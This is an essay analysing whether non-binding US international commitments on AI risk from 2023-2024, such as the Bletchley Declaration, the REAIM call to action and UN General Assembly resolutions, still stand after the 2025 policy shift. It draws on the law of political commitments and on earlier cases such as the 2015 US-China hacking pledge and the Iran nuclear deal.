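# Do the AI risk commitments the United States signed in 2023 and 2024 still stand after its 2025 change of policy?

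## What a non-binding commitment is and how it can end

In 2023 and 2024 the United States endorsed several international texts on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They include the Bletchley Declaration from a November 2023 summit in Britain, resolutions of the United Nations General Assembly, and an understanding between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China also endorsed some of these texts. None of them is a treaty. In 2025 the new administration of President Donald Trump changed American policy on AI and turned away from the language of safety, but it has made no known statement withdrawing the country's endorsement of any of these texts. Whether they still stand depends on what kind of promise they were and how such a promise ends.

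### Treaties and political commitments

A treaty, in the international sense, is a written agreement between states governed by international law. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, list the legal consequences: a duty to observe the terms, responsibility for violations, and remedies such as reparations. A political commitment has none of these. Governments make such commitments, sometimes in solemn words and at the level of heads of state, without meaning to create legal rights or duties.

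Whether a document is binding depends on what the governments intend, and its title settles little. In its *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*, the State Department therefore tells American negotiators to avoid "shall", "agree" and "undertake", to prefer "should" or "intend to", and to call the governments "participants" instead of "parties". In a 2025 submission to the International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts that works on codifying international law, the United States also objected to calling such texts "agreements". The Commission's drafting committee has kept the word. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, presented the committee's definition in June 2026: a written agreement which "as such" creates no rights or obligations, and has no other binding legal effects, under international law.

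Under American law, binding international commitments are much harder to make than non-binding ones. A treaty under Article II of the Constitution needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Presidents can also conclude binding "executive agreements", but they need authority from Congress or an earlier treaty unless the subject falls within the president's own constitutional powers, which most lawyers read narrowly (the usual examples are recognizing foreign governments and settling claims). The president needs nobody's approval to make a non-binding political commitment. Bradley and colleagues found that the executive branch claims the power to make one on practically any topic. They also found no settled account of where in the Constitution this power comes from, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on it. In their view, it is best explained as part of the president's power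 to conduct diplomacy and announce foreign policy.

Presidents like non-binding commitments because treaties are hard to get through the Senate. Bill Clinton's administration sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year and Barack Obama's about five. When a House committee asked Secretary of State John Kerry in 2015 why the nuclear deal with Iran was not a treaty, he answered that "you can't pass a treaty anymore". Bradley and colleagues regard famous cases like the Iran deal as a small part of a much larger practice, most of it out of public view. They collected more than three thousand non-binding texts that American officials had concluded with foreign counterparts. Such texts were the normal way to make international commitments, so the use of this form for the AI commitments doesn't show that Washington thought them unimportant.

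Until 2023 presidents had no general duty to tell Congress about non-binding commitments. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the secretary of state to send Congress the text of executive agreements only. Congress widened the act in December 2022, and the change took effect in September 2023, about six weeks before the Bletchley summit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the secretary must now also send Congress, every month, the text of each "qualifying" non-binding instrument and a description of the legal authority behind it. An instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee writes to the secretary about it. Congress exempted instruments that rest on the authorities of the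 Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, so a pledge on military AI could be exempt, depending on which department's powers it rested on.

These duties apply when officials finalize a commitment or begin to act on it. The Congressional Research Service describes no matching duty to report that a president has dropped a political commitment, so a reader of the monthly reports could learn that a commitment exists and never learn that the White House had stopped honoring it.

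### What a new president inherits

A new president can drop a political commitment immediately, but a treaty binds the United States whoever is president. To leave a treaty, an administration must follow the procedure set by the treaty or by the general law of treaties, which often requires a period of notice. Until the exit takes effect, a breach has legal consequences.

American officials have disagreed, though, about whether such a commitment survives if the new president does nothing. In 1919, senators asked Secretary of State Robert Lansing about a 1917 exchange of notes with Japan. He told them it was only a declaration of policy, good for "as long as the President and the State Department want to continue" it. Some scholars of the period concluded that such a promise was personal to the president who made it. If they were right, the Biden-era AI commitments would have lapsed automatically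 when his term ended at noon on January 20, 2025.

The State Department later took a different position. Robert Dalton, its assistant legal adviser for treaty affairs, collected the Department's statements in a memorandum, *International Documents of a Non-Legally Binding Character* (1994). One concerned declarations that Washington and Moscow had exchanged alongside the START treaty on nuclear arms. The Department explained that no rules govern how states comply with, change or withdraw from a political undertaking, and that a state may withdraw without legal penalty. Until then, the Department said, the state has made a promise, and the other side has "every reason to be concerned about compliance". Dalton also quoted Henry Kissinger, who as secretary of state told the Senate in 1975 that such statements "engage the good faith of the United States" as long as the circumstances behind them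 continue.

On the Department's later view, the promise stands until somebody ends it. This seems the better reading, because governments endorse these texts in the name of the country and other governments rely on them as such. In *The Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements* (1977), still a standard reference, the lawyer Oscar Schachter found it "rather strained" to treat agreements about government action as the personal word of whoever made them. Even in Lansing's day, practice did not strictly follow the theory. Bradley and colleagues cite an arrangement over the Panama Canal that William Howard Taft, then secretary of war, called revocable at will. It outlived Theodore Roosevelt's presidency because later administrations continued to observe it.

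Under Kissinger's condition about circumstances, a government could argue that AI, or the rivalry with China, has changed so much since 2023 that its old promises no longer fit. That argument would be political, and no court would decide it. There are no formal rules on the way either. The International Law Commission's expert on the topic, Mathias Forteau, has asked whether treaty rules on suspension and termination might apply by analogy to non-binding agreements. Oyarzábal (2026), a member of the Commission, replied in *Statement on the Second and Third Reports on Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* that he was reluctant to take this up because it could blur the line between treaties and non-binding agreements.

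### Resolutions of the General Assembly

Some of the AI texts are UN General Assembly resolutions, which work differently from declarations that governments endorse at a summit. Each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote in the Assembly. Its decisions on matters such as the UN's budget bind the members, but on questions of policy the UN Charter allows it only to make recommendations. A resolution on AI is therefore a recommendation to governments, and states do not sign it or become parties to it.

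The Assembly adopts many resolutions by consensus, meaning without a vote, because no state objects. Every government present could therefore accept the text, or at least did not think it worth forcing a vote, though some may have disliked parts of it. Delegations often make statements before or after adoption to explain how they read a paragraph or to dissociate themselves from it, so anyone who wants to know what a state accepted has to read those statements along with the resolution.

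Co-sponsorship is better evidence because a government chooses, on a particular date, to put its name on the draft as a backer, even though the draft can pass without it. The evidence is still limited, since a government may co-sponsor as a courtesy or in return for support on a draft of its own.

A state also has no procedure for taking its name off a resolution once the Assembly has adopted it. It can announce that it no longer supports the text, or vote against the next resolution that repeats it. The Assembly can revoke a resolution, but it very rarely does. In 1991 it revoked its 1975 resolution that called Zionism a form of racism.

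### Why the texts are not customary law

The one way a non-binding text can end up describing a binding rule is through customary international law, the unwritten rules that grow out of what states do. These rules apply whether or not a state has joined any treaty, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) noted in a paper on climate obligations. If the commitments in the AI texts had become customary law, a change of president would not end the United States' duty to follow them.

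The commitments have not become customary international law, and they are not close to doing so. The test, from the Statute of the International Court of Justice, is "a general practice accepted as law". The International Law Commission (2018) divided this into two requirements. First, states must behave as the supposed rule demands, and this behavior must be widespread, representative and consistent. Second, they must do so because they believe the law requires or entitles them to, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*, and not merely out of habit, courtesy or political convenience.

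State practice is hard to show because the AI texts are only a few years old and much of their content is aims and plans to cooperate, not rules that states could be seen to follow. It is even harder to show that states believe they have a legal duty, because governments that choose a non-binding form indicate that they do not regard the content as law, at least not on the strength of that text. The Commission concluded that a General Assembly resolution cannot create a customary rule by itself, though it can be evidence of one or help one to develop. A narrow point, such as human control over nuclear weapons, might one day become customary law, but that would take steady practice by many states and statements from them that they consider themselves legally bound.

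### Four things "void" could mean

Critics who call the earlier AI texts void, and defenders who say they still stand, may be referring to any of four kinds of loss. The distinction matters because one can occur without the others.

In a contract case, ending means losing legal force. The AI risk commitments never had legal force, so they cannot end in that sense. Forteau insisted in his *First report on non-legally binding international agreements* (2024) that texts of this kind can still have some legal effects, and Schachter had earlier given an example. Suppose states share out the seats on an international body by a gentlemen's agreement, and one of them later challenges the election as invalid. The body could reasonably hold that state to the arrangement because the others had relied on it. Such effects are indirect, depend on the case, and do not turn a pledge on AI safety into a legal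 duty.

A commitment's loss of political force between the participants is more serious. Schachter described this force as having two sides. Within each government, the commitment serves as an instruction to officials to act accordingly. Between governments, it entitles each participant to complain about the others' conduct, and none of them can reply that the matter is purely its own affair. A government that abandons the commitment risks its reputation, though less than it would with a treaty. Lipson, in *Why are some international agreements informal?* (1991), argued that states choose informal agreements partly to avoid formal and visible national pledges. A president who walks away from one therefore damages the government's reputation, but usually only modestly.

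A text can also lose its value as agreed wording, which is what "precedent" means here. Diplomats usually look for sentences the other side has accepted before, because officials have already cleared them and it is awkward to reject one's own words. Non-binding texts quite often supply such wording. Bradley and colleagues mention two declarations on the Baltic Sea, from 1988 and 1992, that prepared the way for a binding convention in 1992. Wording can keep this value after the promise it expressed has failed, and it can lose the value while the promise formally stands if one important government decides not to accept a certain phrase in any future document.

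Promises on AI also depend on people to carry them out, in testing institutes, expert panels and follow-up summits. Governments can close these bodies, rename them or give them other work, as the US government did in June 2025 when it turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But officials may continue to cooperate after politicians have lost interest. Bradley and colleagues quote the international lawyer Richard Baxter's remark that bureaucrats keep their word "through force of bureaucratic habit".

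### The signs that a commitment has ended

There is no legal procedure for ending a political commitment, so one has to judge from what governments write and do. The clearest sign is an express withdrawal. *President Trump Begins Second Term by Withdrawing the United States* describes an example. On January 20, 2025, the administration's first day, Trump issued a memorandum disowning a political commitment the United States had made in 2021 to an international deal on taxing multinational companies, negotiated through the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. The administration therefore knew how to renounce a non-binding promise, and its silence on the AI texts is some evidence that it has not renounced them. That evidence is limited, because the tax deal threatened American companies with real costs, whereas a general declaration on AI safety is easy to ignore. An express withdrawal by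 one government also ends only that government's promise, and the others can go on honoring the text and quoting it.

A later text that conflicts with a commitment is harder to interpret. If a government endorses a new document that is incompatible with the old one, or votes against a resolution that repeats what it once supported, it has probably changed its position on the point in conflict, though not necessarily on the rest. Refusing to endorse a new declaration is weaker evidence, because the government may object only to what is new in it. A president who revokes a predecessor's executive order changes the instructions to American officials, but this affects an international promise only if the new instructions prevent officials from keeping it.

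Schachter accepted that states can also end an agreement by ignoring it, but only if they fail to observe it "in a manner or on a scale sufficient to confirm their rejection". A single violation does not end a commitment, and a complaint about the violation even reinforces it, because the complaining government is treating the commitment as still standing. In the AI texts, a pledge to cooperate on research or to promote safe development is so general that almost no conduct plainly breaks it, which makes the pledge hard to end this way but also less valuable.

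Disuse is the weakest sign that a commitment has ended. Governments stop mentioning the text, meetings under it lapse, and officials no longer send it to one another. No length of silence counts as an ending, and what silence suggests depends largely on whether the governments had a reason to mention the text. A promise to consult in a crisis may go unused for years because no crisis occurs. Silence is stronger evidence when two governments negotiate on the subject of a text they both agreed to and neither mentions it.

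Reaffirming a commitment can undo much of the effect of disuse. The strongest reaffirmation cites the earlier text by name, which renews both the promise and its wording, but governments often repeat only the substance. An administration that disliked its predecessor might well accept the predecessor's idea without naming the document it came from. The policy then continues under the new administration, but it remains unclear whether the older text has any standing of its own. The other government may also have its own reasons for citing that text or leaving it out.

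## What became of earlier non-binding US pledges

American presidents inherited non-binding promises from their predecessors before the AI commitments. When Donald Trump first took office in January 2017, he inherited a pledge with China about hacking and a nuclear deal with Iran, both made by Barack Obama in 2015. Trump's officials repeated the hacking pledge within nine months, but he renounced the Iran deal in May 2018. He also inherited three communiqués with China, the oldest from 1972, which he has left in place through both his terms.

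### The 2015 pledge against commercial hacking

In the early 2010s, American officials accused Chinese military hackers of stealing trade secrets from American companies on a huge scale. The Justice Department charged five officers of the People's Liberation Army in May 2014, and in April 2015 Obama authorized sanctions for serious hacking. That summer, before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, newspapers reported that the administration was ready to impose them. Segal and Laskai write in *A New Old Threat*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest officials, to negotiate a way to avoid the sanctions.

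The two presidents announced the result on September 25. According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), neither government "will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. The pledge did not cover spying for national security, because Washington expected all states to do it. Segal and Laskai point out that this exception lets a government that hacks a defense contractor say it did so for security reasons. The two sides also set up a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, with meetings twice a year and a hotline.

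In November 2015, leaders of the G20, the group of large economies that includes China, adopted almost the same sentence. China also made similar promises to Britain, Australia and Canada.

Trump and Xi agreed at their first meeting, in April 2017, to hold a new dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which took place that October. The official American summary, the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue*, reaffirmed the 2015 consensus, setting it out in five points and repeating the promise on theft word for word. It also recorded that both sides considered all the documents from the earlier dialogue to "remain valid". The American officials left out Obama's name, crediting only "the Chinese and American Presidents in 2015". Zhao (2017), in *Cybersecurity talks ramp up, show promise*, a report for the state-run *China Daily*, named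 Obama and remarked on the new administration's consistency.

Whether China kept the promise is harder to establish. The best public figures come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye. FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests, and found 262 network break-ins by them between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. The monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

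The fall in Chinese intrusions began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye attributed it to Xi's reorganization of the military, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure, and regarded the pledge as one event among these. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, and some experts suspected that the hackers had become harder to catch. Morrison (2019), in *China’s Compliance with Certain Commitments on Intellectual Property*, told the Senate Finance Committee that the US government published no statistics. Morrison did find an August 2018 statement in which an American intelligence official put Chinese activity well below its level before the pledge. The pledge probably contributed to the decline, but nobody can say how much.

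By then the hacking of companies had picked up again. In November 2017 the Justice Department charged three employees of a Chinese security firm with breaking into Siemens and two other companies for commercial gain, and in March 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that the Chinese government was still conducting and supporting such theft. Segal and Laskai offer two explanations. Beijing may never have meant to stop, and may only have moved the work from clumsy military units to more skilled hackers in the Ministry of State Security. Or it may have kept the promise while relations were good, and dropped it when Trump's tariffs and investment controls left it little to gain from keeping it. If the second explanation is right, repeating the pledge in 2017 did not protect it when relations worsened.

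The United States responded by holding China to the wording of its commitment. In July 2018 a State Department official said the department was "monitoring" China's adherence and might seek more talks (Mitchell 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). That December, prosecutors charged two men with hacking dozens of companies in association with the Ministry of State Security. Deputy Attorney General Rosenstein said the conduct "violates the commitment that China made" (*Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*). The State Department and Homeland Security were more cautious, saying they were "concerned" about a violation and urging China to abide by its promise (Pompeo and Nielsen 2018, *Joint Statement*). Britain joined them, citing both China's parallel promise to the UK and the G20 sentence (UK government,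 *UK and allies reveal global scale of Chinese cyber campaign*).

China's foreign ministry called the charges baseless and said the government had never taken part in or supported the theft of commercial secrets, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. Claim of Broad Spying Campaign Prompts Chinese Rebuke* (2018). So in December 2018, although American officials thought China was breaking the pledge on a large scale, neither government was arguing that it had ended. Morrison thought, however, that the trade dispute might already have led the two sides to suspend the dialogue.

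### The Iran nuclear deal

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of July 2015 was far longer and more precise than the hacking pledge. Iran accepted inspections and limits on enriching uranium. In return, the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union promised relief from sanctions. The negotiators called both sides' steps "voluntary measures", and nobody signed the document. When Mike Pompeo, then a Republican congressman, asked about the missing signatures, the State Department answered in November 2015 that the plan was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, and reflected "political commitments".

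A non-binding deal with Iran suited Obama because he lacked the Senate votes for a treaty and could already waive most of the relevant sanctions under existing law. In March 2015, before the deal was complete, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen".

Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal more than a year after taking office. He could not ignore the deal until then, because its sanctions waivers expired every few months and had to be renewed. He renewed them during 2017 and again in January 2018, when he warned that it was the last time. On May 8, 2018, he announced the withdrawal and signed a memorandum ordering officials to restore the sanctions within 180 days. He gave the other participants no notice period and did not ask Congress to act.

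Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice that July. The nuclear deal gave it no legal claim, so its lawyers relied on a 1955 treaty of friendship. In October the court ordered Washington to exempt food, medicine and some other goods from the sanctions. Pompeo, by now secretary of state, announced the same day that the United States would leave the 1955 treaty too, but leaving it required a year's notice.

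The UN Security Council also backed the deal. The Council, unlike the General Assembly, can make decisions that bind all members. In Resolution 2231 of July 2015, it only called on states to support the deal, and on the usual reading that wording did not make Obama's promise a legal duty. But the Council used its binding powers to lift its earlier sanctions on Iran and to set out how they could return. If a participant complained of serious non-performance, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that decision.

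The Security Council resolution endorsing the Iran nuclear deal stayed in force after Trump withdrew from the deal. In August 2020 his administration tried to bring back the UN sanctions, arguing that the resolution still listed the United States as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members rejected this, and Joe Biden's administration later withdrew the claim. Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, used the same procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later over the objections of Iran, Russia and China. That part of the deal still worked seven years after the United States left because the Council had written it into a binding decision. The UN resolutions on AI come from the General Assembly, and no binding Council decision backs them.

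### The three communiqués with China

Richard Nixon's visit to China in February 1972 ended with the Shanghai Communiqué, in which each government set out its own views, including where they disagreed. The American side acknowledged that Chinese people on both sides of the Taiwan Strait regard Taiwan as part of one China, and said it did not challenge this view. In a second communiqué, effective January 1, 1979, Jimmy Carter recognized the government in Beijing as the sole legal government of China. In a third, in August 1982, Ronald Reagan's administration said it did not seek a long-term policy of arms sales to Taiwan and intended to reduce them gradually.

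Recognizing a government has legal effects but requires no contract with that government. State Department officials told Congress within weeks of the 1982 text that it was a statement of future policy, not an international agreement, and imposed no obligations under international law.

Every president since has nonetheless said that he keeps to a "one China" policy. Official statements of that policy usually list the three communiqués together with the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which provides for arms sales, and six assurances that Reagan gave Taiwan in 1982. Presidents have interpreted these texts loosely. Reagan wrote in a private memorandum that any cut in arms sales depended entirely on China's commitment to a peaceful solution. George H. W. Bush sold Taiwan 150 fighter aircraft in 1992, which was hard to reconcile with a gradual reduction in sales. In December 2016, Trump publicly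 asked why the policy should bind the United States unless China made concessions on trade and other matters. Two months later he told Xi by telephone that he would honor it.

Trump has kept to this in his second term, at least in words. At the end of his trip to Beijing in May 2026, he said that US policy on Taiwan had not changed (Oelofse, Taha and colleagues, 2026, *Trump says no change in Taiwan policy as China visit wraps*). He has been less predictable on arms sales. After hearing Xi's concerns, he said he had not decided on a major weapons package for Taiwan (Madhani, Weissert and Mistreanu, 2026, *Trump weighs Taiwan arms package after summit aimed at steadying US-China ties*). He also called the package, worth about $14 billion, a good bargaining chip (DW, 2026). If he holds it back, he will come closer to the 1982 text than most of his predecessors did, though respect for its wording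 is unlikely to be his reason.

Beijing values the communiqués and has cited them for decades, nearly always as a set of three. Xi told Biden in Lima in November 2024 that they and the one-China principle were the political foundation of the relationship. After a large US arms sale to Taiwan, the Chinese foreign ministry regularly accuses Washington of violating the 1982 communiqué in particular. Chinese officials quote selectively. They reject the Taiwan Relations Act and the six assurances, and they pass quickly over Beijing's own statement in 1982 that its fundamental policy was to strive for a peaceful solution. In the Chinese version of the 1979 communiqué, the verb for "acknowledge" can also mean "recognize", which makes the American concession look larger than Washington says it was.

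China also seeks new reaffirmations and objects to omissions. When Xi pressed Trump on Taiwan at their meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, China's state news agency reported Trump's assurance that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence (Outlook India, *Trump Xi Taiwan*, 2026). In February 2025, the State Department dropped a sentence with the same meaning from a fact sheet on its website, and the Chinese foreign ministry demanded a correction.

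The legal form of a text seems to matter less to Beijing than its usefulness. The 1984 joint declaration between Britain and China on the future of Hong Kong is a treaty registered at the UN, but in 2017 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called it a historical document that no longer had any practical significance. The US-China communiqués are older, and Washington does not regard them as binding, yet Chinese officials describe them as fully in force.

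China can even keep claiming that the United States agreed to something when the claim has little basis. In 2013 Xi proposed a "new model" of relations between major countries, and Obama's officials spoke favorably of the idea before they stopped using the name. The White House fact sheet on Xi's 2015 state visit did not mention it, but the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs put it first in its *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015). The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit* noted that Washington had not objected when China kept referring to American agreement on the broad concept. In May 2026 Xi asked Trump whether they could create "a new paradigm of major-country relations", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump*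 (2026).

### Why some of the promises lasted

Of these texts, the United States expressly withdrew only from the Iran deal, and that withdrawal mattered more than anything else. Iran had strong reasons to keep citing the deal, and the European governments repeated their support for it, but neither could keep the United States in. Trump had campaigned against the deal, and the need to renew its waivers also forced him to choose whether to stay. Without those renewals, he might have denounced the deal for years without formally leaving. The AI texts, like the hacking pledge and the communiqués, set no such deadlines, so an unfriendly administration can more easily leave them alone.

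The pledges that nobody withdrew from lasted because later leaders repeated them and because one side found them useful. The United States needed the hacking pledge as a basis for accusing China, and China needs the communiqués to restrain the United States over Taiwan. Both pledges stayed in place despite conduct that the other side regarded as a breach. Whether the AI texts are similarly useful to China depends on how its officials cite them, and so far no AI text matters to China nearly as much as Taiwan does.

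The comparison is weak in other ways. These cases are famous, and officials may have quietly forgotten many lesser-known texts. The hacking pledge and the Iran deal also covered specific acts, such as stealing a company's files or enriching uranium beyond a set level, so a government could point to a breach. That is much harder with the general aims in most of the AI texts. The Biden–Xi understanding on nuclear weapons is the AI text most like the hacking pledge, because it is a short, specific statement by two presidents, but outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether either side was keeping it.

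The AI texts are also very recent. The Bletchley Declaration was three years old in late 2026. Three years after the Shanghai Communiqué, Nixon had resigned and the United States still recognized the government in Taipei.

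## What Washington and Beijing each signed in 2023 and 2024

Between February 2023 and November 2024, the United States endorsed ten non-binding international texts on AI risks. China joined six of them, and only those six can serve as precedents between the two governments.

The texts also address two ideas that are easy to confuse. Control risk is the danger that people cannot direct, correct or stop an AI system. Human control is the requirement that a person, rather than a machine, make certain decisions, such as whether to fire a weapon. A government can require an officer to approve every missile launch without accepting that operators might one day lose control of an advanced AI model.

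### The first military summit, February 2023

The Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. About 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups attended, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). On February 16 the participating governments agreed on a call to action. The official list of signatories from the Government of the Netherlands (2023) has 57 names, including the United States and China, while a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, put the number at more than 60. Russia is not on the list because the hosts had not invited it. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa are also missing, according to *The United States Unveils Political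 Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*.

The full text, the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023), has 25 paragraphs. In the sixth, the governments promised to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when they use AI in the military domain. In the twelfth, they stressed the importance of human oversight but admitted that people have limited time and capacity to exercise it. That admission was sensible, because an officer with only a few seconds to check a machine's recommendation is a weak safeguard. The concerns they named were unreliable systems, unclear liability and accidental escalation, and they did not mention AI systems that people might be unable to stop.

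The call to action made few demands. It invited states to write national strategies on military AI, train people and exchange lessons. The governments addressed it to companies and research institutes as well as to one another, and warned that an army that adopted AI too slowly might be at a disadvantage. Reuters called the text "modest", and human rights experts complained that it did not deal with AI-guided drones. Washington and Beijing also disagreed in The Hague about what should come next. The United States presented its own framework, while China recommended working through the UN.

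### The Bletchley Declaration, November 2023

Nine months later, Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited China, although some members of his own party objected. The summit covered civilian AI, especially "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time.

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) ends with a list of 28 countries and the European Union, under the words "The countries represented were", rather than with signatures in the ordinary sense. The list includes both China and the United States. New Zealand joined in October 2024, which suggests that governments still thought the declaration worth joining.

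The governments named control risk twice. In the main passage, they said that substantial risks may come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers and users want. They said these risks arise partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do, which makes their abilities hard to predict. Later, they encouraged developers to be open about how they plan to measure and limit harmful capabilities, in particular to prevent "misuse and issues of control".

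Between these two passages, in the declaration's best-known sentence, the governments saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", from the most significant capabilities of these models. That sentence does not name loss of control as the cause, and the fields the governments were "especially concerned" about were cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. But "unintentional" is hard to read as covering only misuse, and the sentence about control is in the same paragraph. A negotiator could fairly say that China and the United States had both accepted that advanced AI might do catastrophic harm that nobody intended.

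The promises were much weaker than the warnings about risk. The governments resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on frontier risks, to build a shared scientific understanding of them, and to support an international network of researchers. Each would develop its own policies, which they recognized might differ with national circumstances and laws. The short document uses "where appropriate" or "as appropriate" a total of five times. The governments also agreed that countries should consider the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, wording that an administration hostile to regulation could also accept. Their only plan with a date was to meet again in 2024.

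On the second day, a smaller group took up testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the British chair, lists ten countries, including the United States but not China, along with the EU and about ten AI companies. So from the beginning, China was part of the general declaration, but the work of testing models before their release went on mainly among American allies.

### The American declaration on military AI

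American officials presented their framework, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, in The Hague. Under the first version, of February 2023, states should keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical" to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made this promise at a 2022 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The *American Journal of International Law* note called its inclusion the declaration's one significant innovation.

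Washington revised the declaration in talks with other governments, and by November the sentence on nuclear weapons was gone. The final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), as kept in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, does not mention nuclear weapons. Because of the deletion, only Britain and France had joined the United States on this point by the end of 2023. The following spring, CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, urged the United States to keep pushing for agreement on the deleted nuclear norms.

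The final version has ten measures. Steene and Jenks (2023) discussed each one in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, had helped develop the declaration. Military AI must operate "within a responsible human chain of command and control". Senior officials should oversee the riskiest applications, and armed forces should train the people who use AI not to trust it blindly. Under the tenth measure, which comes closest to control risk, states should have safeguards against failure, such as "disengaging or deactivating deployed systems, when such systems demonstrate unintended behavior". Steene and Jenks gave the example of a rocket that destroys itself when it goes off course. That is a familiar engineering problem, quite different from the Bletchley concern about general-purpose models whose abilities nobody fully understands.

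The states that endorsed this declaration said they "will" apply its measures, make their commitment public, release appropriate information about how they are carrying it out, and continue to meet. The verbs in the REAIM text were mostly "recognize," "note" and "invite." Steene and Jenks stressed that none of the declaration is legally binding. It still goes further than anything Washington or Beijing promised in a text they both endorsed, because an outsider can at least check whether a state has published something.

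Vice President Kamala Harris announced on November 1, 2023 that 32 states had endorsed the declaration. Less than two weeks later, Wang reported in the *South China Morning Post* that 45 had, with China "notably absent". *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) put the number at 47 in late November. It had reached 54 by the following March. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) records that the endorsing states then met in Washington and planned three working groups. China never joined. Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons disliked the declaration, which one of them called "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years", because they thought Washington had devised it to head off binding rules.

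### The two UN resolutions of 2024

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, resolution 78/265, without a vote on March 21, 2024. American diplomats drafted it and consulted more than 120 countries. The draft of March 11, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (UN General Assembly, 2024), names 55 original sponsors, including the United States but not China. The United Nations record of the draft lists China as an additional sponsor, so Beijing added its name before the Assembly adopted the text. Lederer's Associated Press report, *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* (2024), counted 123 co-sponsors in all.

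The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good* records that the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, spoke of existential challenges when she introduced the resolution and told the Assembly that the world must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us". But this was only her speech, which China did not endorse. The resolution itself is mainly about development. Its sponsors wanted AI to help achieve the UN's development goals and poorer countries to get a share of the benefits. It applies only to non-military AI.

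The resolution does not cover control risk. Its preamble lists discrimination, false information, privacy violations, accidents and "compound threats from malicious actors" as dangers. The resolution encourages states to promote "human oversight", but its examples are human review of automated decisions and ways for people harmed by them to seek redress. These would help a loan applicant turned down by a bank's software, but they have little to do with whether anybody can shut down a powerful AI system.

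The passages most useful for AI safety concern testing. The Assembly "encourages" states to promote measures to find and reduce risks before developers deploy a system, and ways for outsiders to report faults and incidents afterward. It qualifies this with "where appropriate" and "in line with their national priorities". It reserves the stronger "calls upon" for a few subjects, including human rights, where it asks states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law.

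China followed with its own resolution, 78/311, which the Assembly adopted on July 1, again without a vote. It concerns capacity-building, which in UN language means helping poorer countries get the skills, equipment and money they need to use AI. Its first 28 sponsors included Cuba, Iran, Syria and Venezuela. According to the UN record, the United States then joined as an additional sponsor, along with Britain, Japan, most of the EU and many others. Lederer put the total number of sponsors at over 140.

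Chinese diplomats borrowed heavily from the American resolution for one of their own, adopted three months later. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) reaffirms the American text, resolution 78/265, by number and title. It repeats the promise to bridge "artificial intelligence and other digital divides between and within countries" and most of the definition of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, including the list of stages in a system's life.

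The Chinese text also cuts the end of the American definition, which requires that AI be "privacy preserving, sustainable development oriented, and responsible". Both preambles warn against the "improper or malicious" design and use of AI in almost identical words, but the American text then lists particular harms, while the Chinese text says only that such conduct "could pose potential risks and challenges". The Chinese text has no clause on human oversight and does not mention control risk.

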